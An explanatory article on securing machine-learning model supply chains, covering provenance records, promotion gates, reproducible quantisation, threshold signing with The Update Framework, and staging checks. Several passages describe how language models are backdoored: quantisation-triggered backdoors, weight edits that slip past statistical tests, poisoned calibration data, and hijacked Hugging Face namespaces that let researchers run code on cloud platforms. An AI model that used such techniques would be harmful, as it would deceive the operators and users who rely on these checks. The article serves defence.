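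The Coalition for Secure AI argues that signed records force an attacker who wants to stay hidden to compromise several systems, such as the one that produces the model and the one that manages the signing keys. This is true only if the two systems are separate, because an attacker who compromises a training job that signs its own record can both change the model and sign a record for it.

SLSA does not cover producers who make malicious software on purpose, and it does not assess the quality of their code. A program's level is independent of the levels of the components it uses, so version 41 could have Level 3 provenance for its fine-tuning even if its parent is an open-weight model with no provenance. A draft Dependency track would add a record of components as they come in, and a draft Build Environment track would require hardware that can attest to the state of the build machine. Both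 drafts may still change considerably.

A bill of materials for a machine-learning model lists components such as datasets, parent models and software libraries. The two common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, which is also an international standard. Tan and colleagues use the machine-learning version of CycloneDX 1.6. SLSA compares a bill of materials to the ingredient label on food, and its own guidelines to the hygiene rules that make the label believable. Bills of materials are the quickest way to find every model that used a bad dataset, provided that the people who filled them in listed the dataset. Like an in-toto statement, a bill of materials doesn't prove that they left nothing out.

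### Deciding what to let in

Provenance records protect an operator only if the operator refuses, or at least holds back, models that lack them. Tan and colleagues propose a "promotion gate" that every external model, adapter, dataset and software package must pass before anyone uses it for training, fine-tuning or deployment.

The gate first rejects file formats that can run code when opened. It then verifies any signatures and provenance statements that came with the files, and scans the files and software packages for malicious code. It also reads a second set of claims about the release, such as whether the model comes with its own code and what network, disk and processor access it needs. An organisation that already has monitoring tools can open the files in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and report any suspicious activity to the gate. The gate then allows, quarantines or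 blocks the release, and writes an audit record each time.

In their worked example, a team downloads a checkpoint and tokenizer from a public hub to fine-tune. The files are unsigned, and their format can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines them and records what is missing, what the scan found and what would fix the problem, such as repackaging the weights in a safe format or obtaining a signature. A staff member then decides what to do with them. If the team also opens the files in a sandbox and the files try to contact an outside server, the gate changes its decision from quarantine to block.

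This position paper contains no measured results. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate against a recreated attack on the software library PyTorch, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and some backdoored models. They plan to measure delays, false alarms, and coverage, which is the share of attack steps at which at least one of the gate's policies reacts. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100% on coverage, so that figure will mean little without the false-alarm rate.

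They leave the exact boundary between quarantine and block to each organisation's policy. The example operator could sensibly block a model when the evidence is bad, such as a wrong hash, an invalid signature or a banned format, and quarantine it when evidence is missing, such as an absent training record. If missing evidence also led to a block, staff would get used to overriding blocks, because missing paperwork is common and usually innocent.

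A quarantine that fills up faster than people can clear it has a similar effect. If the operator required every quantised model to come with enough information to repeat the conversion, all 198 popular repositories that Liu and Tsai examined would be quarantined. The operator would do better to download a signed original and do the conversion itself. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning files cannot reliably find subtle backdoors.

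### Repeating a conversion

Quantisation is the hardest step to document. If the original publisher signs the full-precision weights and a stranger signs the compressed copy, both signatures can be valid even if the stranger added a backdoor to the copy. The second signature proves who released the copy, but someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the results to check that the copy came faithfully from the signed original.

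Software developers already do this with ordinary programs. According to figures Liu and Tsai cite, volunteers could rebuild over 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system to exactly the same bytes. Liu and Tsai applied a similar test to 198 repositories, and none passed. The test required the full-precision weights, the version of the conversion program, the calibration data and the build environment (the compiler settings and processor type used to build the conversion program). The weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 repositories, and 19 gave the program's version on their description page, but none recorded the build environment.

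The score of zero measures record-keeping. Liu and Tsai found that someone willing to guess the missing settings can reproduce at least three of the 198 files.

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild their eight test files, from four repositories, using only the information on the description pages, and succeeded with one. Most failures came from the two missing items, the precision recipe and the compiler setting. A label such as "Q4_K_M" means roughly four bits per weight, but publishers often give some parts more bits. One publisher offered a small Qwen model in 23 compressed versions. Liu and Tsai could reproduce none of them from the labels, but reproduced all 23 with the recipes.

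The compiler setting matters because some processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one operation, rounding once, while others round after each operation. Quantisation chooses a scale for each small block of weights, and the tiny difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally good scales it selects. When Liu and Tsai turned the combined operation off, an Arm and an x86 machine produced identical files for all four compression types in that test. The model's perplexity on a standard text was 10.750 instead of 10.744, a difference that could easily be chance. As of September 2026, llama.cpp, the program they studied, still did not turn the combined operation off by default.

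With both items supplied, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five matched on Arm. Two of the three failures on Arm differed only in how the file stored some zeros. The third file, which also failed on x86, came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapts its code to the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce it with any of the six setups they tried.

These matches cover the weights but not the file's header, which Liu and Tsai left out because llama.cpp can write a local file path there. A GGUF header also holds the chat template, so an operator who copies their method should blank out the path and compare the rest of the header to catch changes to the template.

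Before quantising a model, many publishers run it over a sample text, the calibration data, to find out which weights matter most, and save the result in a file called an importance matrix. When Liu and Tsai tried to regenerate one from the same model and text, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly, although the typical difference was about 0.005%. Quantising the model with their own matrix changed 141 of its 335 blocks of numbers. The operator therefore has to keep the original matrix and record its hash.

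### Why a near match is not enough

Rebuilding a model without tampering often produces slightly different files, so an operator might accept a file that nearly matches its own. Liu and Tsai tested whether this is safe, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without tampering, 0.22% of the weights differed between two setups, most of them very slightly. Crude tampering changed each affected weight about twenty times as much, so statistical tests could distinguish it from ordinary differences if it was random and affected enough weights.

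A checker who doesn't know which setup produced a file has to tolerate the differences that any plausible setup might cause, and an attacker can hide changes within that tolerance. In Liu and Tsai's trial, it left room for about two million small random changes. An attacker who chooses the changes carefully needs far fewer. Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly adjusting the weights for a single word, and none of their three statistical tests detected the change. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried. An exact comparison would have detected any of these changes.

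An exact comparison cannot detect an original that someone built to misbehave after quantisation. Rounding turns a range of values into one stored value, so two originals that behave differently can become the same compressed model. An attacker can therefore publish an original that behaves well at full precision and badly once rounded. Liu and Tsai cite *Mind the Gap* (Egashira and colleagues, 2025), which describes such an attack on GGUF files. The compressed model misbehaves even though an honest person did the conversion, a checker reproduced it exactly, and all the records are accurate. An attacker who supplies the calibration data can escape detection in a similar way, because the comparison shows which data the converter used but not whether they were harmless.

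Liu and Tsai ran the published attack code on a model with half a billion parameters and did not get a working backdoor, but they describe the run as preliminary, so it offers little reassurance. The operator must run its safety tests on the quantised model because good results from the 16-bit original may not apply to it.

### Checking a sample

To save time, a checker could rebuild and compare only some randomly chosen parts of a model. Suppose the model has 10,000 parts and an attacker has altered 10 of them. Each random check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on an altered part, and so a 0.999 chance of missing. The chance of at least one hit in k checks is

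1 − 0.999^k

This reaches 95% when k is about 3,000, if the checker can pick the same part twice. If the checker never repeats a part, about 2,590 checks are enough, and 3,000 give a 97% chance.

Even so, the checker has to rebuild more than a quarter of the model to catch an attacker who changed a thousandth of it, and smaller changes take more checks to find. If only one part is different, the checker needs 9,500 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. Real models have many more parts. That helps if the number of altered parts grows too, but an attacker with a specific target has no need to alter more. Liu and Tsai calculate that a quantised model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million blocks, and that about 810,000 checks would be enough to catch an attacker who altered 100 of them.

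That is only 3% of the blocks, but an outside checker also needs to know that their original weights are genuine. With one hash per file, the checker has to download whole files to confirm any part of them, about 14 GB for this model. After that download, a full rebuild takes little extra work, and it is certain to catch even a single altered block.

### Verifying the training run

Verifying training, which means checking whether it followed its record, is much harder than verifying a conversion. It doesn't show whether the data were clean, because a faithful rerun on poisoned data would reproduce the backdoor too.

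The most direct method is to train the model again from the recorded inputs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. If the example operator trained version 41 on a billion tokens of code, the training took about 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10²⁰, operations. If a graphics processor performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent, the rerun would take about 290 processor-hours and cost about $900. Repeating the pretraining of a 70-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 410,000 processor-hours and cost $1.2 million, and many developers train on far more text. The operator can afford to repeat most of its own updates, but is unlikely to repeat the training of an open-weight model it builds on.

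Getting the same weights is a bigger problem than the cost. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and training spreads enormous sums over many processors. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce the published numbers for the importance matrix, even though they only had to run a small model over a fixed text and add up some statistics. In training, each step uses the result of the last, so small differences can grow. An exact match probably requires the same type of processor, the same drivers and libraries, and settings that fix the order of the calculations, which can slow training down. If the operator accepts an approximate match, an attacker could hide changes within the permitted difference, as in quantisation. How much they could hide is unknown until someone measures how much honest reruns vary.

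A version that takes less computation is to save checkpoints during training, hash them, and have a second team repeat a few randomly chosen stretches. Sampling can again miss the tampering. If a run has 1,000 stretches and an attacker tampered with one, repeating 50 of them gives a 5% chance of including it. Storing 1,000 checkpoints of 140 GB also takes 140 terabytes, and to restart from each one the team would need additional data from the optimiser, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights.

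A cryptographic proof could in principle remove the need to repeat any of the training. The training team would publish a proof that a stated program, run on stated data, produces exactly these weights. Checking the proof takes much less work than training, and a zero-knowledge proof lets the team keep the data secret. ZKML, the proof system that Liu and Tsai discuss, applies to inference, when a finished model processes a request, but not to training.

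The obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computation than the calculation it covers. If a proof took 1,000 times as much computation as the training, proving the $900 update would cost $900,000, and proving the $1.2 million pretraining would cost $1.2 billion. The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, but the multiplier would have to fall to single digits before a proof cost about the same as training the model a few more times.

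Hardware attestation takes far fewer resources. The processor signs a statement about the software and files it loaded, and a checker compares that statement with the training record. Liu and Tsai regard it as the fallback for conversions that nobody can reproduce exactly, and most training runs can't be reproduced exactly either. Attestation shows that an approved program ran on the stated inputs, but not that the program is correct, and it shifts the operator's trust to the processor's manufacturer. For the example operator's own updates, an attested run on a locked-down cluster is probably the most practical choice, with an occasional full rerun on matching machines to check that the records are complete enough to repeat the work.

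## Approving a release with several keys

The operator now has a manifest for version 41 and records of how its staff produced the model. At least three of the five key holders must sign the manifest before any server may load the model.

Threshold signing needs no special cryptography. Each signer signs the same manifest separately, and the release tool collects the signatures in a list. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) uses this method because it is simple to build, whereas many purpose-built threshold schemes need an impractical key set-up. Five signatures add only a few hundred bytes to a 140 GB release.

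Servers have to count keys rather than signatures, or a thief with one key could approve a release by signing it three times. The Update Framework, a public specification for secure software updates that grew out of the 2010 design, requires each key to count only once towards the threshold. Servers also need a trustworthy copy of the five public keys and the threshold, because anyone who can edit them can approve any release.

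### Choosing the numbers

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any given key in a year, and each theft is independent of the others. There are ten ways to pick three keys out of five, so the chance that the thief gets exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95². Adding the chances of getting four and all five gives

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12% a year. The same method gives the chance that enough signers are available on a given day. The table assumes that each one is unavailable 10% of the time.

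| Signatures required | Yearly chance that a thief can sign a release | Chance that enough signers are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 97% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 73% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 92% |
| 3 of 11 | 1.5% | Over 99.9% |

Requiring all three of three keys makes theft very hard, but more than a quarter of the time the operator couldn't release anything. Losing a single key also blocks every release, while a three-of-five scheme still works after two losses. Adding signers without raising the threshold makes theft easier because the thief has more people to target, so three of eleven is about thirteen times as risky as three of five.

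The 5% is only an illustration, and the results depend heavily on the keys being stolen independently of each other. If all five employees keep their keys in the same company password manager, whoever breaks into it gets all five. Samuel and colleagues warn that small organisations with too many keys tend to store them together, which leaves them no safer than with one key. They think even requiring two of two keys gives a small project some protection. With the figures used here, the risk of both keys being stolen is 0.25%, and both signers are available 81% of the time.

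### The four roles of The Update Framework

Three valid signatures don't prove that a server has the newest manifest or that none of the signers has lost a key. The Update Framework uses separate sets of keys, called roles, to confirm that a manifest is current and to revoke lost keys. The last column of this table assumes that whoever steals the keys can also answer the servers' requests for updates, for instance by controlling the storage.

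| Role | What its keys sign | Where the keys belong | What a thief gains from this role alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of public keys and thresholds for every role, including root | Offline, several keys | Everything, because the thief can appoint their own keys to all the other roles |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file, with a version number and expiry date | Offline, several keys | Nothing immediately |
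| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline, one key is usually enough | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot file | Online, one key that a program uses often | The power to hide new releases for a limited time |

The targets file serves the same purpose as the operator's manifest, and it has the version and expiry fields that the OpenSSF format lacks. The targets role can also delegate part of its authority. Our operator could let its adapter team sign only files in the adapter directory, then withdraw that permission by signing a new targets file.

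A thief with enough targets keys gains nothing immediately, because a server accepts a targets file only if the snapshot lists it, and accepts a snapshot only if the timestamp file lists the snapshot. According to Samuel and colleagues, who called the snapshot role "release", a thief must control all three roles to install malicious software. A thief who controls only snapshot and timestamp can mix files from different versions.

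This protection is weaker under the current specification if the operator leaves the optional hashes out of the snapshot file. In the 2010 design, that file listed the hash of every targets file, but now only version numbers are required. Without the hashes, a thief with enough targets keys could forge a different targets file with the current version number, and a server that had not yet fetched the real one could not tell the two apart. The operator should therefore include the hashes, which add almost no overhead.

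The specification advises keeping every key offline except those for timestamps and the optional list of mirrors, but Samuel and colleagues expected some projects to automate snapshots as well, which requires keeping the snapshot key online. If one machine holds both the snapshot and timestamp keys, an attacker who breaks into it gets both, and only the targets keys then protect the servers from a malicious update.

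A thief with the timestamp key can keep telling servers that version 40 is the newest, but only until one of the other signed files expires. If the snapshot file lasts seven days, the thief can deceive the servers for at most a week. However, with short expiry dates, a broken signing job can stop updates just as an attacker would. Sigstore suggests refreshing timestamps two or three times as often as necessary and raising an alert at every failure. The operator could make each timestamp valid for 24 hours and sign a new one every eight hours. If the timestamp still expires, the servers should keep running their current model, refuse new updates and alert someone.

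### When every signer sees the same false hash

All of this assumes that the attacker has to steal keys. Samuel and colleagues treat an attacker who can get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to one who has the key. They also assume that a project's internal processes are secure, and that assumption is the weak point for the operator.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone alters the release tool so that it shows all five signers the same false hash. With three of five, the total risk is

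0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011

or 1.1%. Requiring all five signatures would bring it down only to just over 1%, and so would requiring a hundred out of a hundred. Once the shared tool is the likeliest way in, more keys hardly help.

Cryptocurrency companies, which protect their funds with threshold signing, have already lost large sums this way. In February 2025, attackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that all the signers used the same web interface, which the attackers had compromised. NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* says that Bybit required at least three signers, who approved what looked like a routine internal transfer but actually gave the attackers control of the wallet. The signers also had hardware devices, but according to an expert in Communications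 of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they approved the transaction without checking its full details on those devices.

To prevent the same thing, each of the operator's signers should download the bundle, compute its root hash on their own machine, and sign that hash regardless of what the release tool displays. This defeats a tool that shows one hash and submits another. Most of the time is spent waiting for the download.

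But if the attacker has replaced the files themselves, all five signers will download the same poisoned bundle and correctly compute the same hash. They need evidence from another source of which hash is right. The testing team can provide it by signing a report that includes the root hash of the model it tested, and a second team that repeated the conversion can do the same for its result. Each signer should fetch these reports directly, because a compromised release tool could alter or withhold them. A signer who finds that a reported hash differs from the one they computed should refuse to sign.

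Comparing 64 characters by eye is tedious, and people who do it every week will start checking only the first few. A small program on each signer's machine can compare them instead, but if all five signers run the same program from the same internal server, it becomes another shared tool that an attacker could compromise. At least one or two signers should use different software. The test reports also need enough detail for a signer to disagree with the results, because otherwise a signature confirms only that someone ran tests.

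Suppose these steps replace the single 1% risk with a separate 1% risk for each signer's machine. The attacker can get a signature by stealing a key or deceiving its owner, and has about a 6% chance of succeeding with each signer. The chance of getting three out of five signatures is about 0.19%, down from 1.1%. This is still higher than the 0.12% for theft alone because the attacker can combine methods, for example by stealing two keys and deceiving one signer.

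Real machines may be less independent than this. In October 2024, Radiant Capital lost an estimated $53 million although it required three signatures from a pool of eleven people. According to Halborn's *Explained*, the large pool gave the attacker many possible targets, and malware showed the signers legitimate transaction data while they approved malicious transactions. Signers who use their everyday laptops, where they open email attachments or let coding agents run commands, are all exposed to the same kinds of attack. A cheap machine used only to check and sign releases removes most of that exposure. It doesn't stop three signers from colluding, so the operator also has to limit the harm an approved model can do.

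### SolarWinds

In the best-known attack of this type, the attackers inserted a backdoor during the build, so they didn't have to deceive the signers about a hash. The target was SolarWinds, which makes Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. A build server compiles Orion's source code into the files that customers install. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the malware that the attackers put on that server. The malware checked every second whether the server was compiling Orion. When it was, the malware swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, then restored the original after the compiler finished. Before the swap, it checked the hashes of both files so that a mismatch wouldn't cause a build error and attract attention.

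SolarWinds then signed the backdoored component, according to Google Cloud, and shipped it. The component lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation, so a short test would probably have found nothing wrong.

SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that the attackers never modified the source code repository. They made a trial run in October 2019 and put the backdoor into versions released between March and June 2020. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded those versions, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of those customers.

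Five signers with perfectly protected keys would still have approved the same files. Recomputing the hash would have given the correct hash of the poisoned program, and reviewers would have found the stored source code clean. An independent build could have exposed the attack, because a server without the malware would have produced a different program.

SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with separate credentials and compares the results. According to SolarWinds, no single person can access all three, and developers have no control over how the company checks what they build. An attacker would have to break into each environment separately.

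The operator gets the same protection by repeating the conversion on a second machine, and can build its own serving code that way too. For software that is hard to rebuild exactly, *Attestable builds* (2025) proposes instead using hardware attestation to tie the finished program to a particular snapshot of the source code.

### Keeping the keys safe

Two break-ins from August 2008 show that hardware can protect a signing key from theft without preventing its misuse. Samuel and colleagues recount that an intruder got into the server where staff of the Linux distribution Fedora signed their software. A passphrase protected the key, but staff typed it on that server, where the intruder could have recorded it. At around the same time, an attacker reached a signing system at Red Hat, which kept its key in custom hardware. The company believed that the key was safe because extracting it required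 physical access. But the attacker still got the system to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote logins.

A hardware device therefore prevents an attacker from copying a key but not from misusing it. The operator's five signers should each have a device that requires a physical button press for every signature and shows the root hash on its own screen. Otherwise malware on the attached computer can obtain signatures at any time. Samuel and colleagues also suggest generating the keys with different software libraries, because if all five came from the same library, a flaw in it could make them all easy to guess.

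The operator needs the root keys only to change other keys or to renew the root file before it expires, so they can be much less convenient to use. It could keep them in safes in different cities, controlled by people who don't sign releases.

A vulnerability in Unitree's robots, CVE-2026-1442, is a more recent example of exposed keys. VicOne LAB R7's *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks* claims that attackers can use it to make firmware that contains a backdoored AI model, passes integrity checks and reaches robots silently through the manufacturer's update channel. The entry in the US vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), supports only part of this claim. Attackers can obtain key material that protects the firmware and alter an update that a robot will then trust. As of 26 February 2026, the flaw appeared to affect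 all of Unitree's products. But the entry states that there was no publicly documented way to insert a poisoned update without the owner's knowledge.

The severity rating fits the narrower account. Arawa's copy of the record, *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), gives a score of 7.8 out of 10 and specifies that an attack needs local access and some user action. VicOne describes no demonstration of silent delivery. It also cites the flaw as proof that attackers can compromise signing infrastructure, but Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, classifies it in *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) as a hard-coded key, which is a design mistake rather than a break-in.

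A device that receives encrypted model updates has to contain the key that decrypts them, so an owner with enough skill can extract it. If that key is also the only protection against altered updates, extracting it from one device may be enough to forge updates for all of them. With digital signatures, the device checks updates using public keys, which can't be used to sign them. A manufacturer should therefore rely on signatures to prevent forgery, even if it also encrypts its updates to keep them secret.

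### Replacing a key

Suppose a thief steals one signer's device and passphrase. The holders of the root keys sign a new root file, version 8, that drops the stolen key and adds a replacement. The Update Framework requires version 8 to be signed by enough of the root keys listed in version 7 and enough of those listed in version 8. If version 7 requires two signatures and version 8 requires three, the new file needs two from version 7's root keys and three from version 8's, though a key listed in both can count toward each. A server that has been switched off for months downloads every root file it missed, in order, and checks each against the one before. The thief can't use the stolen signing key to add their own keys, because only root keys can change the list.

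Fedora had no such method in 2008. It used the possibly stolen key to sign the package that delivered the new key, so an attacker who had the old key could have sent out a replacement key too.

Removing a key can leave the current release without the three valid signatures it needs. If exactly three people signed the manifest for version 41 and the operator drops one of their keys, servers that restart will refuse the model they were running an hour earlier. The operator should get another signature on the current manifest before it publishes the new root file. It can avoid having to do this in a hurry by collecting four or five signatures when enough people are available, rather than stopping at three.

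SolarWinds had to do this on a much larger scale. In January 2021, the company announced that it would revoke the certificate used to sign the backdoored releases on 8 March, about three months after the attack became public, according to *SolarWinds' News Timeline* (2021). SolarWinds had signed other products with the same certificate, so it had to re-sign them with a new one and re-release them. With a separate key for each product, it would have had fewer products to re-sign.

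An attacker who controls the storage can withhold the new root file, and servers will keep trusting the stolen key until their current root file expires. Samuel and colleagues recommend long expiry times for root files, in some cases several years, partly because many personal computers go a long time without updates. The operator's 1,000 servers are always connected, so it can choose a few months. If the attacker has enough root keys to meet the threshold, replacing the keys this way no longer works. The Update Framework advises assuming that the attacker has already taken over the affected machines. The operator would then have to rebuild its servers and install a new root file by a separate, trusted route.

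Some thefts go unnoticed, so it helps to replace keys on a schedule as well. If nobody noticed any thefts or changed any keys for five years, the chance that a thief had a given key would rise to 23%, and the chance that they had three of the five would be about 8%. Annual replacement keeps the chance of a thief having three keys near the 0.12% in the table.

Departing staff need the same treatment, even when they leave on good terms. If three signers leave and the operator appoints three new ones without removing the old keys, the rule becomes three of eight, which raises the yearly theft risk from 0.12% to about 0.6%. The three former employees could also approve a release on their own. Removing a key without appointing a successor is safer but less convenient, since three of the four remaining signers are available only 95% of the time. The simplest routine is to include the root file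 in the leaving checklist and name the successor before the signer's last day.

### Emergency releases

An operator that discovers at three in the morning that version 41 is leaking data can't wait for office hours. If each signer has a 50% chance of answering the phone, the chance of reaching at least three of five is 50%. With seven signers, preferably in several time zones, the chance of reaching at least three rises to 77%, but the yearly theft risk increases from 0.12% to 0.38%. That is probably a good trade for an operator that runs around the clock.

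An emergency key that can approve a release alone would raise the yearly risk above 5% again. The servers can't check whether an emergency is real, so a thief would target that key. An attacker can also cause an emergency to get people to use the key, for instance by taking the service down and then supplying a malicious update as the fix.

The operator can instead let one person on call take actions that put no new files on the servers, such as stopping version 41 or returning to version 40. Servers normally refuse old manifests to defend against rollback attacks, so the signers have to prepare for a return to version 40. They can do this by listing it as an approved fallback in version 41's manifest. Someone who stole the on-call key could then cause an outage or bring back an older model with known flaws, but could not install a model that the signers had never approved.

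Sometimes rolling back to version 40 is not enough because it has the same fault. The new release should still need three signatures, with each signer independently computing the hash and comparing it with a signed test report. The operator can shorten the tests, and the signers can set the release to expire in a few days instead of several months. After that date, no server can start using the release, so the team must either finish the full tests and sign it again or replace it.

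## Checking an update in staging

Version 41 now has its signatures, and the operator's 1,000 servers start copying it. Each server runs the same procedure on its own copy, because a check on one machine wouldn't verify the copies on the other 999.

### The procedure

The steps below follow the client workflow of The Update Framework, with added checks for compatibility and the allowlist. A server runs them in order and stops if any step fails.

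| Step | What the server does | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trusted keys | Starts from the root file installed with the machine, fetches each newer root file in turn, and forgets any key that the newest one omits | Signing with a revoked key |
| 2. Signatures | Counts the valid signatures on the manifest, one per key, and requires at least three of the five | Substitution of a bundle that the signers never approved |
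| 3. Expiry | Checks the expiry dates of the root, timestamp, snapshot and manifest files | Withholding of new versions |
| 4. Version | Requires the version that the snapshot file lists, which must be newer than the installed one or an approved fallback | Rollback attack; mixing files from different releases |
| 5. Compatibility | Compares the model's name, the serving software and, for an adapter, the root hash of the main model with what the server expects | Delivery of a genuine but wrong model |
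| 6. Sizes and hashes | Downloads each listed file into an empty directory, stops at the listed size, compares the hash, and rejects any extra file | Substitution in storage or transport; endless downloads that fill the disk |
| 7. Allowlist | Looks up the bundle's root hash in the current allowlist | Loading a release that the operator has withdrawn |
| 8. Staging | Makes the directory read-only and marks the bundle as staged | Accidental or malicious edits before activation |

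Steps 1 to 5 need only a few kilobytes of data, so a server can reject an outdated release before it downloads 140 GB. The Update Framework applies the signature, version and expiry checks to the timestamp file first, then to the snapshot file, then to the manifest. The server also records the time at the start and uses it for every expiry check. Otherwise, one of these files could expire between the first step and the last if the download is slow.

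An attacker who controls the network can still block an update by delivering nothing, but the servers raise an alert when the timestamp expires.

An attacker who briefly holds the snapshot and timestamp keys can exploit the version check by signing files with the version number 2,000,000,000. Servers that accept these files will later reject every genuine file as too old. TUF's *Security*, a page from the project behind The Update Framework, calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the operator replaces the keys. When a server finds new timestamp or snapshot keys in the root file, it deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, so it no longer compares new files with the false version number.

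A failed update must not prevent the next one. The server should leave the running model and its trusted key files unchanged, discard the rejected download, try another mirror if the hash was wrong, and report which step failed. A wrong hash on one server may come from a faulty disk, but the same wrong hash on three hundred servers that all use the same mirror is a reason to take that mirror offline.

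The server should hash its own copy of the files, because checking them at the source and copying them afterwards gives an attacker time to swap them. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes such a gap in Google's software for uploading models to Vertex AI, its cloud platform for running them. By default, the software put uploads in a storage area with a predictable name without checking who owned it. If the victim had not used the default area in that region before, an outsider could own it, replace the model in the roughly 2.5 seconds before Google's service read it, and then run code on the machine serving the model. Google finished fixing the flaw in April 2026. A service that compared the file it had read with a signed hash would have rejected the replacement, whoever owned the storage.

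### What the allowlist adds

Step 7 lets the operator block a version even after three people have signed its manifest. Suppose the operator finds a fault in version 41 a week after release, before version 42 exists. Version 41 still passes steps 1 to 6, because its signatures are valid, its manifest hasn't expired, and it is still the newest version. Removing its root hash from the allowlist stops servers from loading it. The allowlist is also useful for adapters, because twenty of them may be in service at once, and checking for the newest version doesn't determine which ones may run. For an open-weight model, the allowlist lets the operator approve one release without approving everything the publisher signs.

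An entry needs a root hash, a readable name and version, and the group of servers that may load it. An adapter trained on one customer's data, for example, should run only on the servers reserved for that customer.

Adding an entry to the allowlist should take as many signatures as a release, which is three of five here. Removing an entry puts no new files on the servers, so the person on call can do it alone by signing a short stop list of hashes, which the servers subtract from the allowlist. The snapshot file should list the stop list's current version. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the storage could withhold the current stop list unnoticed.

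The targets file in The Update Framework already provides most of this. If the adapter team signs its own list, servers still search the main list first, so the team can't override an entry there. The stop list would be an addition, since the specification's way to remove an entry is to publish a new signed file.

The allowlist must be signed because anyone who can edit an unsigned list can change which models the servers accept. It also needs its own version number because an old list can be as harmful as a forged one. Suppose list 12 includes model version 41, and list 13 removes it because it is faulty. An attacker who sends a server list 12 again can bring the faulty model back, because the signatures on the old list and the model are still valid. A server that has received list 13 must therefore refuse list 12, and it should fetch the current list whenever it stages or loads a model.

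### Machines without a network

Some machines, such as those on a ship or in a secure factory, never connect to the internet, so someone carries the bundle, its manifest and the allowlist to them on a disk. Each machine already holds the public keys and can check the signatures offline, so the courier doesn't need to be trustworthy. The first root file has to arrive by a separate route, normally when the operator installs the machine.

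Freshness is harder to guarantee. If the courier comes once a month, a 24-hour timestamp would almost always be out of date. The operator could make the files valid for 45 days, but then a machine might keep loading a withdrawn model for a month or more. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, point out that expiry checks also rely on the device's clock, which someone on site may be able to set back. They add that version numbers still prevent a return to anything older than the machine has recorded, but can't show that somebody is withholding a newer release. The machine can partly protect against a clock that has been set back by storing the latest date it has seen in any signed file and rejecting any earlier clock time.

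### Why a list of known bad models is weaker

An allowlist blocks any file that nobody has examined. A denylist, which blocks known harmful models and allows the rest, would let such a file through, and an attacker could evade it by changing one byte of a listed file.

Public warnings also do little unless the loading software enforces them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged by January 2026, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 code repositories. The number of risky uses is smaller, because the most frequently mentioned model was one that Hugging Face made for automated tests, and a mention in code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model. Among 289 of the models examined more closely, the flags concerned unsafe file formats and operations, and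 none concerned a backdoor. A list built from such scans would therefore be little help in finding poisoned weights.

Fine-tuning a model also changes its hashes. Nguyen and colleagues found that other people had fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 new ones, and that the database had flagged 43 of these. Some of the other 376 may be harmless, for instance because their makers switched to a safer format. But a server that checked hashes against the database would have accepted all 376, even though no one had decided they were safe.

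The same choice arises for programs that scan pickle files, where the lists contain functions that a file can call when it loads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared existing scanners. ModelScan, which uses a denylist, missed every example of a new type of attack that the paper identified. Fickling, which uses an allowlist, flagged 99.6% of the harmless files it managed to scan and couldn't process the new attacks. That false-alarm rate would make an allowlist useless for a public hub, which has to judge millions of strangers' files by general rules. Our operator has only a few dozen bundles and can write an exact allowlist for each.

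### Requesting a model by hash

Many programs request a model by name and load whatever comes back. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a study from Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, Unit 42, explains how this can go wrong. A model's name on Hugging Face consists of its author's account name and a title. When an author deletes the account, anyone can register that account name and upload a different model under the old title.

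If the author deletes the account, programs that request the model get an error, so its users may notice. It is harder to notice when the author moves the model to a new account, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name and users have no reason to change their code. If the author then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and the same code downloads the stranger's model.

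Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two large cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI still offered models, marked as verified, whose authors no longer had Hugging Face accounts. The researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own computers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they got into the container where it ran. The same approach gave them access on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They removed the code afterwards, and their article describes no real attack of this kind. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim, sometimes in default settings that users may never check.

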